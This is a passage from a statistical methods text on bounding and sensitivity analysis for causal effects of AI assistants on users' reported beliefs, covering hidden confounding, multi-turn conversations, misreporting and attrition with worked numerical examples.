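An algorithm called autobounds handles both kinds of program. Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), in *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings*, designed it for variables with a limited number of values, such as yes or no. The user has to supply four things:

- the quantity to bound, such as the average treatment effect;
- a causal diagram, including any hidden confounders;
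- any further assumptions, for example that the assistant never pushes anyone away;
- the data, which can be incomplete or come from several studies.

The algorithm turns the diagram into types and everything else into equations and inequalities about each type's share of the population. It then searches for possible populations that fit the data and produce ever more extreme effects, while also computing an outer range that is certain to contain every possible effect. When the range of effects it has found matches the outer range, the bounds are sharp. A user who runs out of time can stop autobounds early and report the outer range, which may be too wide but is still valid. An ordinary search might get stuck at a value that isn't the true extreme and report a range that is too narrow.

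Duarte and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated experiment in which some people ignored their assigned treatment. The true effect on the population was −25 points. The algorithm's range was −63 to +37 points without the exclusion assumption and −55 to −15 with it, and the narrower range establishes that the effect is negative. They then added the false assumption that nobody did the opposite of what they were told. The algorithm reported that no possible population fitted both the data and the assumptions. The standard instrumental-variables method gave no warning and estimated an effect of −74 points on the people who follow their assignment, about twice the true −36.

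However, an assumption can be wrong even if it doesn't contradict the data. If the user leaves a hidden confounder out of the diagram and the data happen to fit, autobounds will return a narrow, misleading range. The user still has to justify the assumptions, even though the program can find everything that follows from them.

### Where computation becomes infeasible

The number of types grows very quickly. If an assistant has *n* versions and a belief has *n* possible levels, the basic linear program in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) has nⁿ × n unknowns. That is 8 when *n* is 2, 15,625 when *n* is 5, and 100 billion when *n* is 10. The paper also gives a much smaller program with identical bounds, but only for the questions it studies.

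Bounds are harder to compute for conversations. If the assistant chooses between two replies at each of five turns, there are 32 possible sequences of replies, and a yes-or-no belief can respond to them in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) ways, even without counting the user's own messages. Autobounds first removes redundant types, but the time to solve a polynomial program can still grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. Duarte and colleagues solved their examples in seconds, and Cooper and colleagues report that computation is not usually an obstacle in applied work. But *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) warns that methods of this kind may fail to converge in more complex settings.

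Beliefs measured on a scale from 0 to 100 need a further approximation. Cooper and colleagues extended autobounds to such outcomes by sorting the answers into bins, five by default, and using the ends of each bin to keep the bounds conservative. More bins preserve more detail but create more types. Analysts can simplify a long conversation in a similar way by keeping only the last two replies, which leaves 16 ways a yes-or-no belief can depend on them. But this assumes that earlier replies affect the belief only through the later ones, which would be false if the assistant won the user's trust in its first few messages.

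## How much hidden confounding would overturn a finding?

If the analyst in the running example assumes that nothing hidden influenced the assistant's choice of reply, the effect is 20 percentage points. If the analyst assumes nothing, it could be anywhere from −40 to +60. Sensitivity analysis makes an assumption between these two by capping the strength of hidden confounding. The cap is a number called a sensitivity parameter, which comes from judgement, not from the data. A higher cap gives a wider range of possible effects, and the lowest cap at which a conclusion fails is its breakdown value.

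The idea comes from a dispute about tobacco. In 1958 Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might lead people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered him in 1959. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so if smoking were harmless, the predisposition would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers (recounted in Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*). Even if only predisposed people got lung cancer, the two groups' cancer rates would differ only by the same factor as their shares of predisposed people. A gene with such a strong effect on smoking seemed unlikely, which strengthened the case against cigarettes.

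Less hidden confounding is needed to overturn a weaker finding. Zhao and colleagues also describe a 1990 review of observational data, which concluded that dietary carotenoids reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene, a carotenoid, than among men who didn't. The most likely explanation is that people who take supplements already tend to be healthier and better off.

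### One hidden confounder, measured four ways

Suppose the analyst has the assistant's replies and the users' later beliefs, but not the users' messages. The data could then come from a population in which the assistant persuades nobody. Half of the 1,000 users would believe the claim whatever they heard, and the other half never would. The assistant makes its argument to 60% of the first half and 40% of the second. Of the 500 users who hear the argument, 300 believe the claim, compared with 200 of the 500 who don't, the same 20-point gap as before. Four widely used methods measure the strength of such a confounder in different ways.

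In 1987 Paul Rosenbaum proposed a method for matched pairs, in which the analyst pairs each user who heard the argument with a similar user who didn't. His parameter Γ (gamma) limits how far the odds of hearing the argument can differ between two users who look alike in the data. In the population above, the odds are 60 to 40 for the first half and 40 to 60 for the second, so they differ by a factor of (60/40) / (40/60) = 2.25.

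Rosenbaum's method tests Fisher's hypothesis that the assistant changed nobody's belief, and gives the largest p-value that the cap allows. Suppose that in 180 pairs only the user who heard the argument believes the claim, and in 80 pairs only the other user does. With no effect and no hidden confounding, the two kinds of pair would be equally common. With no effect and Γ = 2, hidden confounding alone could make the first kind two thirds of the 260 pairs, or about 173, so 180 would be unremarkable. The worst-case p-value is below 0.01 at Γ = 1.5, passes 0.05 at about Γ = 1.8, and is about 0.2 at Γ = 2. Turning this test into a range of effects usually requires assuming that the treatment affects everyone equally, which is a poor assumption for persuasion.

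Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model, from 2006, needs neither the pairs nor the equal effects. Its parameter Λ (lambda) limits how much knowing the hidden confounder could change a user's odds of hearing the argument:

1/Λ ≤ (odds given the recorded data and the confounder) / (odds given the recorded data alone) ≤ Λ

In the imagined population, the overall odds are 1 and the odds for the first half are 1.5, so Λ is 1.5. Λ is smaller than Γ because it compares a user with the average rather than with a user at the opposite extreme. The model does not limit how well the confounder predicts beliefs.

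### The range at Λ = 2

To find the effect, the analyst needs to know how many of the 500 users who got the neutral reply would have believed the claim after hearing the argument. The analyst can estimate this from the 500 who did hear it, but the two groups may contain different mixes of people. Setting Λ = 2 assumes that no kind of person is more than twice as common in one group as in the other.

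Among those who heard the argument, 60% believe the claim and 40% don't. The lowest possible figure for the other group comes from making believers half as common there, at 30%. Non-believers would then make up 70%, which is 1.75 times their share in the first group and so within the cap. The highest figure comes from making non-believers half as common, at 20%, which leaves 80% believers. If everyone heard the argument, the share of believers would therefore be between

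0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.70

For the neutral reply, the same steps start from 40% believers. They imply that between 20% and 70% of the users who heard the argument would believe after a neutral reply, and between 30% and 55% of all users would. The effect is therefore between 45 − 55 = −10 and 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points.

| Λ | Effect, in points |
|---|---|
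| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 20 |
| 1.2 | +12 to +27 |
| 1.5 | 0 to +33 |
| 2 | −10 to +40 |
| 3 | −20 to +47 |
| No limit | −40 to +60 |

The range first reaches zero at Λ = 1.5, which is the breakdown value for the conclusion that the argument raised belief. With only 1,000 users, allowing for sampling error lowers the breakdown value to about 1.3. Zhao and colleagues do this by drawing many new samples at random from the data, computing the lowest and highest effects in each, and building a confidence interval from the results.

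Their own formula gives a wider range at Λ = 2, from −14 to +50, because it lets each user's weight vary separately without checking that the weights add up to a possible population. At the upper end, it treats the 500 users who heard the argument as if they represented 1,200 people, although the study had only 1,000. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, proved that such ranges are almost always too wide and showed how to compute the sharp ones, which in this example run from −10 to +40. Both methods give a breakdown value of 1.5 here, but in other data a range that is too wide can make a finding look easier to overturn than it is. In one of Dorn and Guo's examples, where a recorded variable strongly predicts the outcome, the older range can be any number of times wider than the sharp one.

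### Why the E-value is larger than Λ

Λ limits only the link between the confounder and the AI's reply. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, also measure the link between the confounder and the outcome. Both of their measures are ratios:

- *a* is how many times more common some level of the confounder is among users who heard the argument than among the others.
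- *b* is how many times more likely users at one level of the confounder are to believe the claim than users at another level, when both received the same reply.

They proved that confounding can inflate a risk ratio by at most

(a × b) / (a + b − 1)

In the running example, the risk ratio is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. A confounder with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2 could account for a ratio of at most 4/3 ≈ 1.33, so part of the association would remain. The formula holds for any number of hidden confounders taken together and needs no assumption about their form, but the claim that *a* and *b* are at most 2 is an assumption.

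VanderWeele and Ding introduced the E-value in 2017. It is the strength that both links must reach if they are equally strong and confounding explains the entire association:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5) = 2.37

For the lower confidence limit of the risk ratio, about 1.32, the E-value is 1.97.

The E-value of 2.37 is larger than the breakdown value of 1.5 because it assumes a weaker link between the confounder and belief, not because the finding is more robust. By Bayes' rule, *a* is the same ratio that Λ limits. A confounder that predicts belief perfectly, like the one in the imagined population, needs an *a* of only 1.5, which is Cornfield's condition. If *a* is 2, *b* must be at least 3, and if *a* is 1.6, *b* must be at least 9. If the two are equal, both must be at least 2.37, the E-value. A confounder can therefore explain away the finding even if one of its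 links is weaker than 2.37, provided that the other is strong enough. The breakdown value is the better guide for someone who suspects a confounder that almost determines what people believe, and the E-value is better for someone who thinks both links are moderate.

The last of the four methods starts from omitted-variable bias, the error in a regression that leaves out a relevant variable. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed it in 2020 for linear regressions, and Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, use a later version that doesn't assume straight-line relationships. It describes the confounder by two percentages. R²_Y is the share of the remaining variation in belief that the confounder explains, and R²_D measures how much it improves predictions of who hears the argument. In the running example, the largest possible error is

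0.98 × √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D))

where 0.98 reflects the spread of beliefs and the sizes of the two groups. The robustness value is the percentage at which the two measures, set equal, give an error as large as the estimate. For an estimate of 20 points, it is 18%. In the imagined population, R²_Y is 100% and R²_D is only 4%, which also gives an error of 20 points.

| Measure | What it describes | Value that could explain the whole 20-point gap |
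|---|---|---|
| Γ | Difference in the odds of hearing the argument between two similar users | 2.25 |
| Λ | Difference between one user's odds and the average for similar users | 1.5 |
| E-value | Links to the reply and to belief, as equal ratios | 2.37 |
| Robustness value | Links to the reply and to belief, as equal percentages | 18% |

Analysts can also apply these caps to a study that finds no effect, where the worry is that confounding has hidden one.

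### Judging whether a value is plausible

No cutoff separates robust findings from fragile ones. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) collects 11 E-values from four published medical studies. Researchers in a smoking study, with E-values from 1.83 to 3.69, thought it not very plausible that confounding explained their findings. Those in a back pain study, with E-values from 1.32 to 1.92, called their findings moderately robust. Xiang and colleagues then gave the details to four language models. Three calculated every E-value correctly, but their interpretations of low values differed. On whether confounding could explain a back pain result with an E-value of 1.32, Claude answered "highly likely", while ChatGPT and Gemini answered "possibly".

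Benchmarking is a more disciplined approach. The analyst measures how strong a recorded variable would have been as a hidden confounder, then uses that strength as a reference point for confounders that weren't recorded. In the running example, the benchmark can be the user's message. The assistant argued 80% of the time after a sympathetic message and 20% of the time otherwise, so the odds were 4 and 1/4, and Λ for the message is 4, far above the breakdown value of 1.5. Yet adjusting for the message left an effect of 5 points, because the message predicts belief only moderately well. Among users who received the same reply, those who wrote a sympathetic message were at most 1.71 times as likely to believe the claim. Ding and VanderWeele's formula with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1.71 gives 1.45, just short of the 1.5 needed to explain the whole gap. On the percentage scale, the message has an R²_D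 of 36% and an R²_Y of 4%, so the largest error it could cause is 15 points, which is exactly the confounding it produced.

The remaining 5 points are much more fragile. Their breakdown value is about 1.14, so within each kind of message, another hidden variable would need to change the odds of hearing the argument by only 14% to explain them away. A variable that affected those odds as strongly as the kind of message does would far exceed that threshold.

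### A case from Booking.com

Bach and colleagues describe how the travel company Booking.com used benchmarking. The company wanted to know whether adding an extra to a hotel booking, such as a taxi or a rental car, leads customers to make more bookings later. An experiment wasn't feasible because the company couldn't force people to buy extras. The main worry was customer loyalty, which leads people both to buy extras and to return, and which the company could measure only indirectly. The published numbers come from simulated data because the real figures are confidential.

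Adjusted for variables such as season, purpose of trip and membership level, the estimate was 0.123 extra bookings per customer over six months (confidence interval 0.107 to 0.139). The robustness value was 5.4%, or 4.8% after allowing for sampling error. The team used the membership variables as a benchmark for loyalty. These had an R²_Y of 11% and an R²_D of 0.3%. Although 11% is above the robustness value, 0.3% is so small that a confounder as strong as the membership variables could lower the estimate only to 0.084. The team concluded that the effect was positive.

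The true effect in the simulation was 0.070, so the benchmark's performance can be checked. The analysis correctly found a positive effect, but its range of 0.084 to 0.162 did not include the true value. Even the wider range that allows for sampling error, 0.071 to 0.176, narrowly missed it. The actual bias was 0.053, about a third more than the 0.039 that the benchmark allowed for. In the company's real analysis, the lower bound became negative under the strongest benchmark, which combined all of the indirect measures of loyalty. Data scientists and other experts at the company judged confounding of that strength implausible, so their conclusion depended on this judgement as well as on the calculations.

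### When the hidden confounder is the belief itself

Benchmarking works poorly in studies of belief if nobody recorded what people believed earlier. What someone thinks about a tax today depends heavily on what they thought last month, probably much more than on their age, location or subscription. Without that earlier belief, the strongest confounder is missing and every available benchmark is too weak. Loyalty posed a similar problem for Booking.com, but the company had several indirect measures of it.

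A strong prior belief can bias a finding only if it also influences what the AI does. Λ already allows the confounder to predict belief perfectly. Bach and colleagues similarly note that, with their measures, the possible error stays finite even when R²_Y is 100%, but analysts must always limit R²_D. This limit may be easier to justify for an AI system than for a doctor, because the belief can affect the system only through what it reads.

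If the log omits the assistant's memory of earlier chats, a developer could measure the link by sending the assistant the same message many times with different memories and counting how often it argues for the claim. If it did so between 45% and 55% of the time whatever was in memory, its odds would stay within a factor of 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22 of even. The effect in the running example would then be at least 11 points, however strongly users had felt beforehand. But this works only if the test covers the memories that real users have. It also doesn't help when users decide whether to use the assistant, so researchers then need to ask people about their beliefs before they start using it.

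Another check is a negative control, an outcome that the suspected confounder would affect but the AI can't have. If an assistant gave some users an argument about a new tax, the control could be how all the users in the study voted the year before. If those who heard the argument had voted differently from the others, the groups differed before the conversation. Similar votes would be weaker evidence that the groups were alike, since prior views on the tax may have little to do with past votes.

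### Comparing with a randomised group

If a company randomises the replies for some users, it can check how far off estimates from its ordinary logs are. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) does something similar for a job training programme with random eligibility. The random eligibility gives bounds on the effect that don't require an assumed limit on confounding, and the paper uses these bounds as a reference for choosing Λ.

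In the running example, suppose a small experiment finds an effect of 5 points, while the logs without the messages show a gap of 20. The range of effects first includes 5 when Λ reaches about 1.4, so the hidden confounding must be at least that strong. This is only a minimum, and in this example Λ for the message is 4. The comparison is most useful for questions the experiment didn't cover, such as other topics or longer periods, but the analyst must then assume that confounding is no stronger there.

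Researchers can also combine a random offer with a cap on confounding. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, derive sharp bounds from the two together and use them to study how Medicaid coverage affects emergency department visits in the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment. In the earlier example of an assistant offered at random, the effect on the whole population lay between −11 and +29 points. If hidden differences can change the odds of accepting the offer by at most a factor of 2, the range becomes 0 to +20. With a factor of 1.5, it is about +4 to +17, which excludes zero.

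### Confounding at every turn

All these calculations treat the AI's influence as a single decision, but a conversation contains many. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) study how well data from one way of making decisions can predict the results of another, a task called off-policy evaluation. For an assistant, this could mean using old conversations to predict what users would believe if a new version always argued for the claim.

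A simple example shows how small distortions build up. Half of the users already lean towards the claim, and nothing the assistant writes changes anyone's belief. At each turn, the assistant is slightly more likely to give an argument to users who lean towards the claim than to the others. If the hidden leaning can shift the odds of this by a factor of 1.2, the chances are about 55% for users who lean towards the claim and 45% for the others. After one turn, the users who were given an argument are about 9 points more likely to believe the claim than those who weren't.

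After ten turns, users who lean towards the claim are 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6 times as likely as other users to have heard an argument at every turn. About 86% of the users with this history believe the claim, compared with 14% of those who never heard an argument, so the data show a gap of 72 points even when the true effect is zero. After 20 turns, the factor is 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 and the gap is about 95 points. These factors are crude because they compare the two most extreme histories. Among users who heard six arguments and four neutral replies, those who lean towards the claim are over-represented by a factor of only 1.44. But a company that wants to know what an assistant would do if it always argued has to rely on the extreme histories. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that bounds of this kind become uninformative after more than a handful of decisions.

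A finding is harder to overturn if hidden confounding affects only one decision. In Namkoong and colleagues' sepsis example, doctors may base the first decision about antibiotics on things they don't record, then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. Similarly, an assistant might use a since-deleted user profile to write its opening reply and base every later reply on the logged conversation. The factor of 1.2 then applies only once, so confounding alone could produce a gap of at most 9 points, however long the conversation lasted.

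Even then, the result depends on how the bound is calculated. A naive bound multiplies or divides every outcome's weight by the cap, whichever is worse, even if the resulting weights are impossible. Namkoong and colleagues instead search for the worst set of weights that still average to 1, a restriction much like Dorn and Guo's. They compared giving antibiotics at the start with withholding them in a sepsis simulation where the true confounding was Γ = 5 at the first decision. Their bounds showed that antibiotics were better for any cap up to 5.6, which is above the true level. The naive bounds could no longer show which policy was better once the cap reached 1.75. Both methods still need overlap, which Namkoong and colleagues found to be a problem beyond about ten steps.

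### Can bounds survive a long conversation?

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, reweight single steps (a recorded situation, an action and the situation that follows) instead of whole histories, so they don't have to multiply together a factor for every turn. This gives sharp bounds on a policy's long-run average result, even if the process never ends.

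Kallus and Zhou's method requires that people in the same recorded situation have the same mix of hidden traits whichever policy has been running. This can hold if the hidden trait is fixed, like social status, or drawn afresh at each step, but it fails if earlier actions influence the trait. They warn that without such a restriction an analyst may need to be "exponentially conservative", or infinitely so when there is no last step.

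The method fails when an assistant changes what users believe and those beliefs then influence its next reply through something the log doesn't contain, because the confounder is then a product of earlier replies. This is a serious problem for studying beliefs, since it is the case researchers want to study. The problem doesn't arise if beliefs affect the replies only through recorded messages.

Later methods rely on similar restrictions. *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) assumes that new hidden factors arise at each turn. The analyst can then work backwards from the last turn, finding the worst average result that the cap allows at each turn and carrying it back to the turn before. With Λ = 2, this worst average is halfway between the ordinary average and the average of the lowest third of results.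 For the users who heard the argument in the running example, that is halfway between 60% and 0%, or 30%, as before.

Under this assumption, errors can add up instead of multiplying. Suppose each reply moves a user's belief by at most 1 point on a 100-point scale, these movements add up, and a new hidden mood each turn shifts the odds of that turn's reply by a factor of 1.2. The moods could then distort the comparison by about 0.09 points per turn, or 0.9 points after ten turns. The assumption might hold for moods, but it doesn't hold for political convictions, which persist from one message to the next.

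*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) derives sharp bounds for sequences of decisions without a sensitivity parameter, by assuming that each hidden factor acts within a single stage and then disappears. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) extends Tan's model to treatments over time, and shows that the data determine the sharp bounds but that practical estimators are hard to build. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) uses an E-value for each period of a study to find the periods in which hidden confounding could most easily erase an effect. If those periods were the opening turns of a conversation, a company could randomise the assistant's replies in those turns only.

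Limiting hidden confounding does not limit reporting error. Kallus and Zhou, for example, assume that the outcome of interest depends only on the recorded situation, so their method would bound an assistant's effect on survey answers or clicks rather than on the beliefs or preferences behind them.

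## What if people's reports of their own minds are distorted?

Randomly assigning people to an AI system removes confounding but not reporting errors, because the AI can change how people answer without changing what they believe.

Such errors can arise when participants try to behave as they think the researchers want, a problem studied in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018). In an invented example from the paper, a man would naturally give a stranger $4 out of $10, whether or not the stranger knew about the choice. If he learns the stranger knows, he guesses the researchers want generosity and gives $5. If he learns the stranger doesn't know, he guesses they want selfishness and gives nothing. An experiment that randomised what people learned would find a $5 effect, although the true effect is zero.

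### Correcting a yes-or-no answer

Suppose a randomised study finds that 55% of people report agreeing with a claim after using an AI system, compared with 50% of those who didn't use it. Let *p* be the share of a group who believe the claim, *s* the probability that a believer reports agreement, and *f* the probability that anyone else does. The share who report agreement, *q*, is then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p), which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f)

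If 10% of believers and 10% of non-believers give the wrong answer, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1. The true share of believers is (0.55 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 56.25% with the AI and (0.50 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 50% without it, so the effect is 6.25 percentage points. Errors that are equally common with and without the AI shrink the gap, here to 80% of its true size, but can't create one or reverse its sign. The correction enlarges the sampling error in the same proportion as the gap.

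Measurement error is a more serious problem when it is differential, meaning that it differs between groups. Suppose the AI also makes everyone 5 points more likely to report agreement, whatever they believe, so that *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.15 in the AI group. The true share of believers is then 50% in both groups. The same kind of error can also hide an effect, as the last row shows.

| Reported agreement, with and without the AI | How the AI changes reporting | Believers, with and without the AI | Effect, in points |
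|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | Not at all | 56.25% and 50% | +6.25 |
| 55% and 50% | 5 points more likely to report agreement | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | Not at all | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 5 points less likely to report agreement | 56.25% and 50% | +6.25 |

If the AI shifts everyone's chance of reporting agreement by *d*, the effect is

τ = (raw gap − d) / (s − f)

Here *d* is a sensitivity parameter. Its breakdown value is the raw gap, 5 points, however accurate the answers otherwise are. If half of each group believes the claim, a 5-point shift occurs if one in ten of the non-believers who used the AI say they agree out of politeness when they otherwise wouldn't have.

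*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) provides a method for this type of error. The example is just as fragile on a ratio scale, since 55% is only 1.1 times 50%. An AI would produce the whole gap if it made both believers and non-believers 1.1 times as likely to report agreement.

The error rates are hard to measure. Researchers can compare what people say about voting with official records, but no such record exists for beliefs. Asking everyone twice wouldn't determine the rates either. If 10% of believers and 10% of nonbelievers answered wrongly in each round, and their mistakes were independent, 18% of people would change their answer even if no one changed their mind. But the AI group's two rounds of answers would look the same if only 50% of the group believed the claim, and 94.7% of believers and 15.3% of the others reported agreement.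 A third round could distinguish these explanations if mistakes were independent between rounds, but someone who agrees out of politeness once will probably do it again.

### Bounds on misreported beliefs

An analyst who doesn't know the error rates can still set an upper bound on them. Molinari describes two models that Horowitz and Manski compared in 1995. In the contaminated model, errors are unrelated to the truth, as when some people click without reading the question. In the corrupted model, errors may depend on the truth, as when people hide an unpopular belief.

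Suppose errors affect up to 10% of the answers in each group. If the errors are unrelated to belief (the contaminated model), the share of believers is between 50% and 61.1% with the AI and between 44.4% and 55.6% without it, so the effect is between −5.6 and +16.7 points. If the errors may depend on belief (the corrupted model), each share could be up to 10 points higher or lower than reported, so the effect is between −15 and +25 points. We can no longer conclude that the AI raised belief once errors may affect 5% of answers in the contaminated model, or 2.5% in the corrupted model.

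Assumptions about the direction of the errors narrow the range. Molinari (2008) gives sharp bounds on misclassified outcomes under various assumptions about the number and type of errors. For example, if believers always report agreement and at most 10% of non-believers falsely report it, the effect is between 0 and +10.6 points. These assumptions would suit a claim that is embarrassing to reject, but not one that some people are embarrassed to accept.

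### When people misreport their use of the AI

Researchers sometimes ask people whether they used an AI system instead of assigning them to use it or not, and those answers can be wrong too. Imai and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, analysed a similar problem in a field experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe. In 2004, the organisers of a national forum randomly assigned leaders to 148 groups that discussed how the government should spend money. Researchers wanted to know whether groups followed their leaders' preferences, but asked the leaders about those preferences a week after the meetings. A leader who had lost the argument might have reported the group's decision as his own view, either because the group had persuaded him or because he wanted to look effective.

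Imai and Yamamoto assumed that leaders told the truth whenever the group's decision matched their original preference, and that their reports were at least somewhat informative. Under these assumptions, the true effect can be no larger than the raw gap, and its lower bound is never above zero. Nondifferential error, by contrast, makes the raw gap smaller than the true effect.

To apply their formula to the running example, suppose the 1,000 users reported for themselves whether they had heard the assistant's argument. Half say they did, and 60% of these believe the claim, compared with 40% of the rest. Assume that chance determined who actually heard it, and that people misreport only in ways that fit their current belief. Some believers who never heard the argument say they did, and some non-believers who heard it have forgotten. The argument's effect on belief could then be anywhere from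 about −83 to +20 percentage points.

Knowing how many people really heard the argument can change the conclusion. If the company revealed that 30% did, the effect would have to lie between −71 and −24. The 200 people who say they heard the argument but don't believe the claim must have heard it, since by assumption no one else would give that combination of answers. So at least two thirds of the 300 who heard it don't believe the claim.

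### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants in a study of persuasion can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. De Quidt and colleagues bound the effect of such guesses by deliberately making them stronger. They tell some participants that the researchers expect a higher response than normal, and others that they expect a lower one. If these messages push at least as hard as any hints already in the study, the undistorted average lies between the two groups' averages. For a treatment effect, the researcher gives both messages in the treated group and in the comparison group:

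- lowest effect = treated people told "lower" − untreated people told "higher"
- highest effect = treated people told "higher" − untreated people told "lower"

They tested the method in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, who did one of 11 tasks such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or pressing keys for pay. A weak message said that the researchers expected a higher or lower response, and a strong one said that participants would be doing them a favour by giving it. Average responses to the two weak messages differed by 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the difference was not statistically significant. With the strong messages, the difference averaged 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. In the test of whether pay increases effort, the range of effects excluded zero even with the strong messages.

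De Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects are probably modest in typical experiments, but a modest distortion can matter when the effect is small. If a yes-or-no question splits people evenly, the standard deviation is 50 points. That makes 0.13 standard deviations 6.5 points, which is more than the 5-point gap in the example. If both groups were that sensitive and their ordinary answers lay midway between the two extremes, the effect could be anywhere from −1.5 to +11.5 points.

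None of the 11 tasks measured beliefs. De Quidt and colleagues cite the closest evidence, a study by Mummolo and Peterson in which similar messages had modest effects in experiments on free speech and partisan news. A study of persuasive AI may need the strong messages, since the conversation already gives people a strong hint about the researchers' aims. A problem specific to beliefs is that someone who hears that the researchers expect more agreement may take this as evidence for the claim, in which case the message changes the belief it was supposed to help measure. The method also covers only misreporting that comes from guesses about the researchers' aims, so other reasons for misreporting need a separate allowance.

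### How far apart are the answers on a scale?

Many surveys ask people to choose from several ordered answers, which researchers then convert to numbers and average. The choice of numbers can determine which group has the higher average.

| Group | Disagree | Unsure | Agree | Average, scored −1, 0, 1 | Average, scored −1, 0, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI | 25% | 35% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
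| Without the AI | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Both scorings put the answers in the right order. They differ only in the assumed size of the change in belief from "unsure" to "agree", which the survey didn't measure. A rating from 0 to 100 has the same problem, because moving from 50 to 60 may take a larger or smaller change in conviction than moving from 80 to 90.

The difference between the two groups' averages has the same sign under every scoring that keeps the answers in order if one group's share of answers at or above each point on the scale is at least as large as the other's. The example doesn't meet this condition because the AI group has more people at both ends. If 10% of the AI group had chosen the lowest answer, 50% the middle and 40% the highest, its average would be higher under any such scoring.

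Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a deeper objection in 2019, in a critique of research on happiness. People who give the same answer can differ in how strongly they hold the view, so even answers that pass this test don't show which group has the higher average. Suppose conviction runs from 0 to 100, and in both groups people who disagree average 20 and people who are unsure average 50. If the 40% who agree in the AI group average 65 and the 30% who agree in the other group average 95, the AI group has the lower overall average, 53 compared with 60.5, even though more of its members agree. The answers alone can rule this out only if they follow an extreme pattern that real surveys almost never produce.

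Economists have replied in several ways. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argue that many reversals would require people to use the scale in implausible ways. In the table, the AI group scores higher only if the step from "unsure" to "agree" is more than 1.5 times as large as the step from "disagree" to "unsure". This threshold works like a breakdown value, and readers can judge whether a ratio that large is plausible.

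Le-Yu Chen and colleagues propose comparing medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change which group has the higher median. Both medians in the example fall within "unsure", so finding the higher one requires assuming how people are spread within that answer. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer use response times, assuming that people answer faster when their view is far from the border between two answers. Response times could mislead in a study of AI influence, since someone who has just discussed a topic may answer quickly without holding a stronger view.

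A researcher can also report shares instead of averages, for example that the AI raised the share who agree by 10 points and the share who disagree by 15. All of these replies work only if the AI doesn't change what people mean by their answers. If hearing good arguments on both sides makes people demand more certainty before they say "agree", agreement could fall while conviction stays the same.

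### People who never answer

Some people leave before the final question, and the AI may be the reason. Suppose a study has 500 people with the AI and 500 without it. In the AI group, 400 answer and 220 of them (55%) believe the claim. In the other group, 450 answer and 225 of them (50%) believe it. If we assume nothing about what the missing people believe, the AI's average effect across all 1,000 people lies between −11 and +19 percentage points.

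Lee bounds give a narrower range, but only for people who would answer whether or not they got the AI. Molinari recounts that David Lee developed them in 2009 to study Job Corps, an American training programme with randomly assigned eligibility. Researchers could see wages only for people with jobs, and the programme could affect who had one. Ji, Lei and Spector (2026) explain in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* that the method assumes the treatment can cause some people to answer or cause some not to answer, but not both.

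Here we assume that the AI makes some people leave but never makes anyone stay. Then all 400 people who answered with the AI would also have answered without it. The 450 who answered without it include about 50 who would have left if they had used the AI, but nobody knows which 50. If all 50 are believers, removing them leaves 175 believers out of 400, or 43.75%. If none are, removing them leaves 225 out of 400, or 56.25%. The effect on people who would always answer is therefore between 55 − 56.25 = −1.25 and 55 − 43.75 = +11.25 points.

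If both groups had the same response rate, no one would need to be removed and the range would shrink to a single number. But equal rates are reassuring only if the one-direction assumption holds. If an assistant annoyed 50 sceptics into leaving but kept 50 supporters who would otherwise have left, the response rate would stay the same and the comparison would still be distorted.

Information from before the conversation can narrow the range. Suppose the 50 extra people all come from those who seemed sceptical at the start, and only 45 of the sceptics who answered without the AI are believers. The calculation can then remove at most 45 believers, so the upper bound falls from 11.25 to 10. When there are many pre-conversation variables, an analyst needs a statistical model to predict people's answers, and a bad model could make the range falsely narrow. With Ji and colleagues' method, a poor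 model makes the range wider than necessary but still valid in large samples, provided the experiment is randomised with known assignment probabilities.

### Using a language model to fill in missing answers

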